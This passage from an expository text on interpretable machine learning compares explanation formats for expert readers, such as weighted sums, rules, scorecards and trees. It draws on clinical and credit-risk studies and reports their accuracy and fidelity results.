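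8. Record wrong answers, time and repeated mistakes. Count the people who fail the practice questions as part of the result, since they will receive the explanation as well.
9. Ask which format readers prefer only after the test, and report it separately.

Testing 30 readers per format on 20 cases each is enough to detect a large difference. If average accuracy is about 70% and readers' underlying abilities vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the margin of error on the difference between two formats is about 7 points. That is small enough to detect a gap like the 13 points between trees and weights on mushrooms, but detecting a 3-point gap would require more than five times as many readers.

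## Choosing a format for expert readers

The volunteers in the wine experiment saw only "Type 1" and "Type 2", so they couldn't tell whether the network's judgments made sense. A physician or a credit officer usually can, and may read an explanation mainly to find mistakes.

Experts also know the units of their field, so a weight per year of age or per $1,000 of debt means something to them, and it matters less that rules avoid converting one unit into another. They expect many factors to count. A physician who has taken a patient's history and read the test results may distrust an explanation that mentions only two findings, even if those two determine the model's answer. Experts check whether each feature moves the answer in the direction they expect. Because they know where the records come from, they can also notice a feature that shouldn't be in the model.

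But experts can still be short of time. An emergency physician with a patient waiting is in a worse position to work out a weighted sum than a volunteer at home.

### Do physicians dislike weighted sums?

Fung and colleagues claimed that experts find weighted sums unintuitive, but didn't test this with any experts. One reason to believe them is that clinical decisions rely heavily on established protocols, often in the form of rules (Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability and Continuity*). A physician can compare a learned rule with the protocol and see where they differ, which is much harder with a column of weights.

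In 1990, Igor Kononenko, a computer scientist at the University of Ljubljana, reported that physicians rated the explanations of a naive Bayes classifier above those of a decision tree. Experts also seemed to prefer the naive Bayes explanations to a single if-then rule.

Naive Bayes starts from how common a diagnosis is and adjusts the estimate for each finding. *Naive Bayesian Classifier and Continuous Attributes* (Kononenko, 1992) explains the method's answers as a sum of information gains. A finding that doubles the estimated probability adds 1, and a finding that halves it subtracts 1. Suppose a disease affects one in 16 of a clinic's patients. A fever makes it four times as likely, a swollen gland makes it twice as likely, and a normal blood test makes it half as likely. A patient with all three gets +2, +1 and −1. The total of +2 raises the estimate from one in 16 to one in four. The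 method is "naive" because it treats the findings as unrelated, so if two findings always occur together, it counts the same evidence twice.

This is a weighted sum, but it is easy to read. Someone who wants to know why the estimate is high can look for the largest positive numbers. The list also covers every available finding, which suits a reader who expects many factors to count. In his overview *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis*, Kononenko likewise makes naive Bayes transparent by presenting it as evidence for and against a diagnosis.

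The physicians were giving opinions, and opinions were an unreliable guide for lay readers. Naive Bayes also needs numerical features cut into ranges first, so the explanation was more like a scorecard with fractional points than a formula. Kononenko and Fung could therefore both be right, since physicians may dislike multiplying a measurement by −1.42 but still be comfortable with a list of findings that count for or against a diagnosis.

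### Rules that point the wrong way

A rule can be short and accurate but still seem wrong to an expert. Suppose a lender's records include many students with no debts or credit history, who often default on their first loan. A rule-learning program might produce "if savings are above 0.5 and debt is above 0.1, approve". This may fit the records well, but a credit officer will object to requiring a minimum level of debt.

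In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) tested a way to prevent rules that contradict medical knowledge. They ran a rule-learning program with and without monotonicity constraints on two datasets, one about screening for dementia and the other about the risk of intellectual disability. The constraints let the program use a feature only in the direction that medical knowledge supports. For example, a poor memory score could count towards dementia but never against it.

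The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them in practice, though they may not actually do so. Since the constraints didn't reduce accuracy here, there is little reason to leave them out when the directions of the effects are well established. When the directions are less certain, a constraint could hide a real but surprising effect.

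Experts can check the direction of each feature's effect more quickly in a weighted sum than in a rule set. A sum with ten features has ten signs to check, whereas a rule set may use the same feature in dozens of conditions. However, a sign describes a feature's effect when the other features stay the same, and experts may be used to thinking about a feature on its own.

### A chart and a short tree in coronary care

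The Heart Disease Predictive Instrument is a logistic regression that US researchers developed for patients with suspected acute ischemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart. It turns seven yes-or-no findings into a probability. Physicians didn't have to calculate anything, because a pocket card listed the 54 possible results, from 4% to 90%.

Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, tried a worksheet version of the instrument in the emergency department of a Pittsburgh hospital. Once its use was optional, physicians used it for 2 of 71 eligible patients. Corey and Merenstein then interviewed the six physicians who had used it most. Only one thought the calculation took too long, but none thought they learned anything new from it, and none wanted to keep using it.

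The physicians had also noticed that a patient whose heart trace showed a heart attack in progress could get the same score as a patient with an old and much less alarming abnormality. A lay reader would probably never have noticed this fault, but physicians who saw it happen lost confidence in later scores.

Their verdict may have been too harsh. Among the 16 patients whom physicians sent to the intermediate care unit, the share without ischemia was 71% in the control group and zero in the group with scores. The difference was statistically significant, but 16 patients is a very small sample, and the result for all monitored beds was not significant.

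In *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) gave the card to trainee physicians at a small rural hospital in alternate weeks. The trainees sent 57% of patients with suspected ischemia to the coronary care unit in weeks with the card and 53% in weeks without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

But the rate had been 90% a few years earlier. It fell to 56% before the trial began, after Green described the instrument and the hospital's high admission rate at a departmental conference. It was still only 64% in the six months after the trial. In interviews, the trainees couldn't recall the probabilities on the card but remembered which findings it used. Green and Mehr think that learning what to look for was enough to improve the decisions.

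To show that this was possible, they worked out how two simple methods would have done:

- **A short tree.** Send the patient to the unit if the heart trace shows a change in the part called the ST segment. Otherwise, send the patient there if chest pain is the main complaint and at least one other finding is present.
- **A tally.** Send the patient to the unit if more than two of the seven findings are present.

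The tree and the tally both did about as well as the regression and the trainees at identifying heart attacks. Green and Mehr never gave either one to physicians, so some later accounts are wrong to describe this as a practical victory for a short tree over a regression chart. Their calculations show that a simple method could have matched the regression on these patients, 59 of whom had heart attacks, but not whether anyone would have followed it.

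The fall in admissions has other possible explanations. More than two years separated the two sets of records, and different trainees had arrived. Private physicians at the same hospital kept sending patients to the unit at the old rate, which makes a general change in practice less likely. In an editorial on the study, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, Hagen (1997) doubts that a single talk caused the fall, since the trainees also got informal feedback over several months.

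Simple formats have failed in practice as well. Hagen describes a chest-pain protocol that other researchers built by recursive partitioning, which splits cases repeatedly to produce a decision tree. A later trial found no significant change in admissions. In a commentary published with Corey and Merenstein's study, the physician Stephen Gehlbach cites a short list of criteria for ordering skull X-rays after a head injury. Nearly 80% of the X-rays physicians ordered were for patients who met none of the criteria.

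*Decision Rule Improves Cardiac Triage* reports a better result at another hospital. Among emergency patients who had no major complications, the share sent to less intensive units rose from 21% to 36% after physicians received a decision rule. Nobody compared the rule with a weighted sum, so the result shows that a rule can help experts, but not that its format was the reason.

### One equation, simplified in stages

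Lumadjeng and colleagues measured both what experts like and what it costs to give it to them. They started from the kind of equation introduced earlier with the 42-feature loan model:

score = constant × (feature 1)^(exponent 1) × (feature 2)^(exponent 2) × …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, with the exponents as weights. When the constant is positive, features with positive exponents raise the predicted risk and those with negative exponents lower it.

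They then derived four simpler forms. All of them keep the direction of each effect but drop other information.

| Form | Features | Values | Strength of each effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | All | Exact | Exact |
| Pruned equation | Strongest only | Exact | Exact |
| Directional rule | Strongest only | Exact | Dropped |
| Scorecard | Strongest only | High or low | Rounded to points |
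| Tally | Strongest only | High or low | Dropped |

In a small example, a model predicts credit-card default from the share of the credit limit in use (with an exponent of 1.4), months in work (−0.9) and age (−0.4). A scorecard gives 5 points for high credit use, 3 for a short time in work and 1 for low age, and flags anyone with at least 6. A tally flags anyone who meets at least two of the three conditions. The tally therefore flags a young borrower who has just started work but uses little credit, while the scorecard gives that borrower only 4 points and does not.

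The directional rule reads "predict default when credit use is high, time in work is low and age is low". This looks like an ordinary rule with three conditions, but it has no separate thresholds. It replaces every exponent with 1 or −1, so the score is

credit use ÷ (time in work × age)

and the rule predicts default when that score is high enough. Suppose one borrower has values of 8, 2 and 5 on the model's scales, and another has 4, 1 and 5. Both score 0.8, because the second borrower's shorter time in work makes up for lower credit use. A reader who took "high" to mean "above 5" would think that the rule covers only the first borrower.

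The directional rule therefore expresses a weighted sum in words. Unlike a conjunction of thresholds, it lets features trade off against each other, but readers who take the commas to mean "and" will miss the trade-off.

### What each simplification costs

Lumadjeng and colleagues tested every form on four financial datasets, training five models on each. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision here means the share of flagged borrowers who defaulted, not the share on which an explanation agrees with a model. The area is the average of that share as the lender catches more of the defaulters. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the share of defaulters in the data.

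| Dataset | Random | Full | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Credit-card default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Pruning barely lowers the score, even when it cuts the loan equation from 42 features to seven. This is partly because Lumadjeng and colleagues removed features only while the score on a separate validation set stayed within 0.01 of the original. Another method, which forced the equation to use few features during training, picked the same features on three datasets and nearly the same ones on the fourth.

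The directional rule loses a lot on loans but very little on the other default data or on account fraud. The scorecards and tallies lose a lot on almost every dataset.

That doesn't show that scorecards are bad in general, because Lumadjeng and colleagues set every numerical cut-off at the feature's median. They did this to isolate the effect of replacing exact values with "high" or "low". But a median cut-off labels half of all cases as high, which is too coarse for finding rare events. The card-fraud equations kept three features on average. If those features are unrelated, about one transaction in eight meets all three conditions. Fraud makes up 0.17% of transactions, so even if that eighth contained every fraud, only 1.4% of its transactions would be fraudulent. The measured scores of 0.017 and 0.018 are close to this. Lumadjeng and colleagues blame the anonymised features in this dataset,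 but the median cut-offs alone would be enough to produce scores this low.

The loan scorecard's two strongest features are total interest received, with an exponent of 1.92, and total payment, with an exponent of −1.77. Because the exponents nearly cancel, the equation mostly measures the share of the borrower's payments that went on interest. On logarithmic scales this gives a diagonal boundary, like the one between savings and debt. Two median cut-offs capture only the corner where one feature is high and the other is low. Few borrowers will be in that corner, because interest is part of total payment and the two tend to rise together.

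A rule can also predict outcomes well without being faithful to the model's ranking. On credit-card default, the directional rule predicted outcomes as well as the full equation, but the Kendall's tau between their rankings was only 0.744. On card fraud, pruning barely changed the precision-recall score but lowered tau to 0.698. Tau also counts pairs of harmless transactions, whose order hardly matters to an investigator. An investigator could accept the loss of fidelity, but it would be unacceptable to an auditor who needs to know how the deployed model ranks customers.

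After adjustment, all the forms also gave well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that, for example, about 10% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% defaulted. Calibration alone doesn't make a form useful for choosing between borrowers, because a system that gives everyone the average risk is also perfectly calibrated.

### Predicting the loss in advance

The loss of fidelity from using a directional rule can often be estimated before anyone builds it. Lumadjeng and colleagues calculate the correlation r between the logarithms of the full and directional scores from the exponents and the way the features vary together. They convert it into a predicted tau with

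tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

If the logged features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and pruning has removed only negligible ones, r² equals the earlier measure of how evenly the weights are spread, divided by the number of features kept. For exponents of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4, that measure is about 2.5 out of a possible 3, which gives a correlation r of 0.91 and a tau of 0.73. Both would be 1 if the exponents were equal in size.

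Across 15 models on three of the datasets, the full calculation differed from the measured tau by 0.017 on average. On account fraud, the average difference was 0.236. The main features there are counts, such as the number of accounts that share an internet address, and many cases have the same count. These ties make the conversion to tau less accurate.

### What finance professionals and AI researchers preferred

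Lumadjeng and colleagues then showed the four simplified forms of one loan model and one account-fraud model to 36 people, without saying how well each form performed. Respondents rated how easy each was to understand and said which they would prefer to use in practice. The comparison by profession covers 34 of them, 14 with a background in finance or risk and 20 AI researchers.

Finance professionals picked the directional rule in 57% of assessments and a scorecard or tally in 29%. AI researchers picked a scorecard or tally in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. Both groups rarely chose the pruned equation.

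The difference in support for the directional rule is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The gap was 39 points, with a margin of error of about 31 points if each person tended to make the same choice for both models. Three of the finance professionals also did AI research, so the groups weren't entirely separate.

It is also unclear whether people understood the format they chose. Between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction, but the questions only tested whether readers knew the direction of an effect. A credit officer could answer them correctly while wrongly believing that a directional rule requires every condition to hold. Directional rules may be popular partly because they look like simple rules.

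The respondents didn't have to make a decision with any of the forms, and they didn't know that their choice could reduce accuracy. The forms the AI researchers liked best performed worst on the loan data.

A closer reading of the models might have changed some preferences. Six of the seven loan features, such as total interest received, exist only after the lender pays out the loan, so the model can be used to monitor existing loans but not to decide whom to lend to. High income also counts towards default in the model. That could be a real effect among people with the same payment record, but a credit officer would want to know why. The directional rule makes an explanation more important, because it raises income's exponent from 0.22 to 1, giving income the same strength as interest received.

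The account-fraud model contains a more serious example. Its equation uses a customer's sex with an exponent of 0.01, so switching that feature changes the score by about 7%. The scorecard must give every feature at least one point, and it flags cases that score at least 8 of 9 points. A shared internet address and a shared device together earn only 7, so a case with both is flagged only if the sex indicator is 1 or the purchase value is low. The tally requires all four conditions, so it never flags anyone whose sex indicator is 0.

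The directional rule distorts this model too. With an exponent of 1 and the scale that Lumadjeng and colleagues use, switching the sex indicator multiplies the score by about 1,000. The small average loss for account fraud comes from five models, which kept three features on average, so it may not apply to the four-feature version that respondents saw. In each of these forms, simplification turned an almost irrelevant feature into an important one, and an expert who reviewed only the original equation would have missed the change.

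### Teachers and property professionals

Many experts who use models know their own field but have no training in statistics. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. The school staff saw models predicting which pupils would fail, and the property staff saw models predicting which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

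Each participant saw two of four displays: a decision tree with its diagram, a linear regression with its formula and cut-off, a black-box model alone, and a black-box model with SHAP, which divides one prediction into a positive or negative contribution from each feature. Participants also saw which features mattered most to each model overall. For each model, they predicted its answer for one case and named its most important feature.

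The transparent models had no significant advantage over the black boxes, either for making predictions or for naming the most important feature. School staff predicted best with the unexplained black box, and property staff predicted best with SHAP. The formula worked relatively badly for predictions but well for naming the most important feature. Trees worked worst for naming it, because many people chose the feature at the top of the diagram or one near the bottom, even though the instructions had told them which features mattered.

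About a third of the time, participants reported being confused. School staff who reported confusion predicted much less accurately than those who didn't, except with the unexplained black box. Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information overloaded them. That is possible, but people who struggle with a task for any reason may also report confusion.

These results are a reason not to assume that professionals can read a tree or a formula. They are weaker evidence about which format is best, because each person made only one prediction per model and had nothing at stake. The question about importance was also confusing, because participants were shown a particular pupil or house but were asked about the model as a whole.

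The models' accuracy is more useful for choosing a format. Bell and colleagues also measured precision among the top quarter of cases, since a school might be able to tutor only a quarter of its pupils.

| Model shown | Pupils: accuracy | Pupils: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| Linear regression | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
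| Black box (random forest) | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |

For pupils, the weighted sum was as precise as the black box, and the tree was 12 percentage points less precise. A school that chose the tree because it looked simpler would have given more of its tutoring places to pupils who didn't need them. For houses, the tree was as precise as the black box, and the weighted sum was slightly less precise.

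The pupil data also had a fault that a teacher might have spotted. Two features, absences and past failures, included data from the year whose results the model was supposed to predict. Bell and colleagues noticed the problem but couldn't separate the years.

### Deciding what to give an expert

"Experts" is too broad a category to design for. A cardiologist, a loan officer and a model auditor know different things, and the same cardiologist needs one format in an emergency and another when deciding whether the hospital should adopt the model.

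| Expert's task | Format to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or audit the whole model | Pruned equation or weighted sum | Whether experts can account for each direction and each feature |
| Judge one case with a computer at hand | List of contributions for that case | Whether related findings count twice |
| Act quickly from memory | Short tree or checklist | How many serious cases staff miss when they use it |
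| Choose which cases to inspect first | Score from the weighted sum | Precision among the cases at the top |
| Compare the model with a written protocol | Rules | Whether disagreements come from the model or from a poor surrogate |

How much fidelity an expert can give up depends on whether the simpler form explains the model or replaces it. If a checklist replaces the model on a hospital ward, the hospital should measure how well the checklist identifies sick patients, and its agreement with the model is secondary. If the model still makes the decisions, any disagreement between the two can mislead someone, even when the simpler form is right about the outcome.

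The acceptable loss of accuracy should be set before experts see the candidate formats, in terms they can judge, such as missed heart attacks per 1,000 patients or wasted inspections per month. Otherwise, they may choose the most familiar format and accept whatever error comes with it.

For the loan equation, a lender could adopt the seven-feature pruned version as its working model, which would lower the precision-recall score by 0.001. Staff could use the directional rule as a reading aid, with a note that its conditions offset each other and that it treats weak effects as strong ones. If staff had to score borrowers by hand, the lender should fit new cut-offs for the scorecard instead of using medians, and could include interest as a share of total payments as a single item. Credit officers should then review the scorecard separately, since they wouldn't learn what it does from approving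 the equation.
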